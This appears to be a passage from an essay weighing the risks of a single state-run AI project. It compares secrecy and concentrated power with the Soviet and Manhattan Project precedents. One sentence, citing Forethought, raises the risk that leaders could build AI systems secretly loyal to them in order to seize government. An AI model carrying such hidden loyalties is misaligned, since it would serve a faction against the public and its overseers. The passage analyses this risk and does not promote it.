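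### Secrecy, power and democratic control

Forethought thinks a single Western project would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. A single project would have fewer outside experts who could notice and expose wrongdoing than several laboratories would. It could also keep its best systems for itself, since no competitor would force it to sell them. Its leaders might find it easier to build AI systems secretly loyal to them, which could help a small group seize control of the government.

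Aschenbrenner fears private executives more. He argues that democracies have learned to control armies that could overthrow them, whereas the special arrangements for governing AI companies failed their first test. Both dangers are plausible, and a merged laboratory run by a private contractor could combine them.

The Soviet bomb project is a warning about concentrated power. Beria supervised both the secret police and the laboratories. After Stalin died, Beria's colleagues arrested and shot him. Malenkov accused him of arranging the hydrogen bomb test without telling the rest of the leadership. Malenkov was justifying the arrest, so he may have exaggerated, but the charge was plausible because so few of the leaders knew what the project was doing.

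Supporters of public ownership can fairly reply that the Soviet state belonged to the public only in name. Soviet citizens could not vote Beria out, sue Mayak or read about either in a newspaper. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders want AI agencies that are open, transparent and answerable to Congress, and Senator Bernie Sanders wants Senate-confirmed commissioners. No Soviet case tests such a system. Norway's sovereign wealth fund and America's national laboratories are better evidence of whether a democracy can run public enterprises honestly.

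The closest democratic precedents for a secret program in a race, though, are much less encouraging. Hanford released radioactive iodine over people who knew nothing about it. Aschenbrenner himself notes that most of Congress, and even the vice president, did not know about the Manhattan Project. He suggests that the Senate confirm the leaders of an AI project so that this doesn't happen again.

The two main arguments for state control also conflict over secrecy. Democratic control requires the public to know what the laboratories are building and what has gone wrong, but under the security argument, researchers would work in guarded buildings under constant monitoring so that China learns as little as possible. Legislators with security clearances could oversee some of the work, as they do for intelligence agencies, but voters would have to trust them. Some readers who commented on Schneier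 and Sanders's essay did not trust the government that much. One expected the current administration to use public AI for authoritarian control, and another did not trust governments "whoever the top person is".
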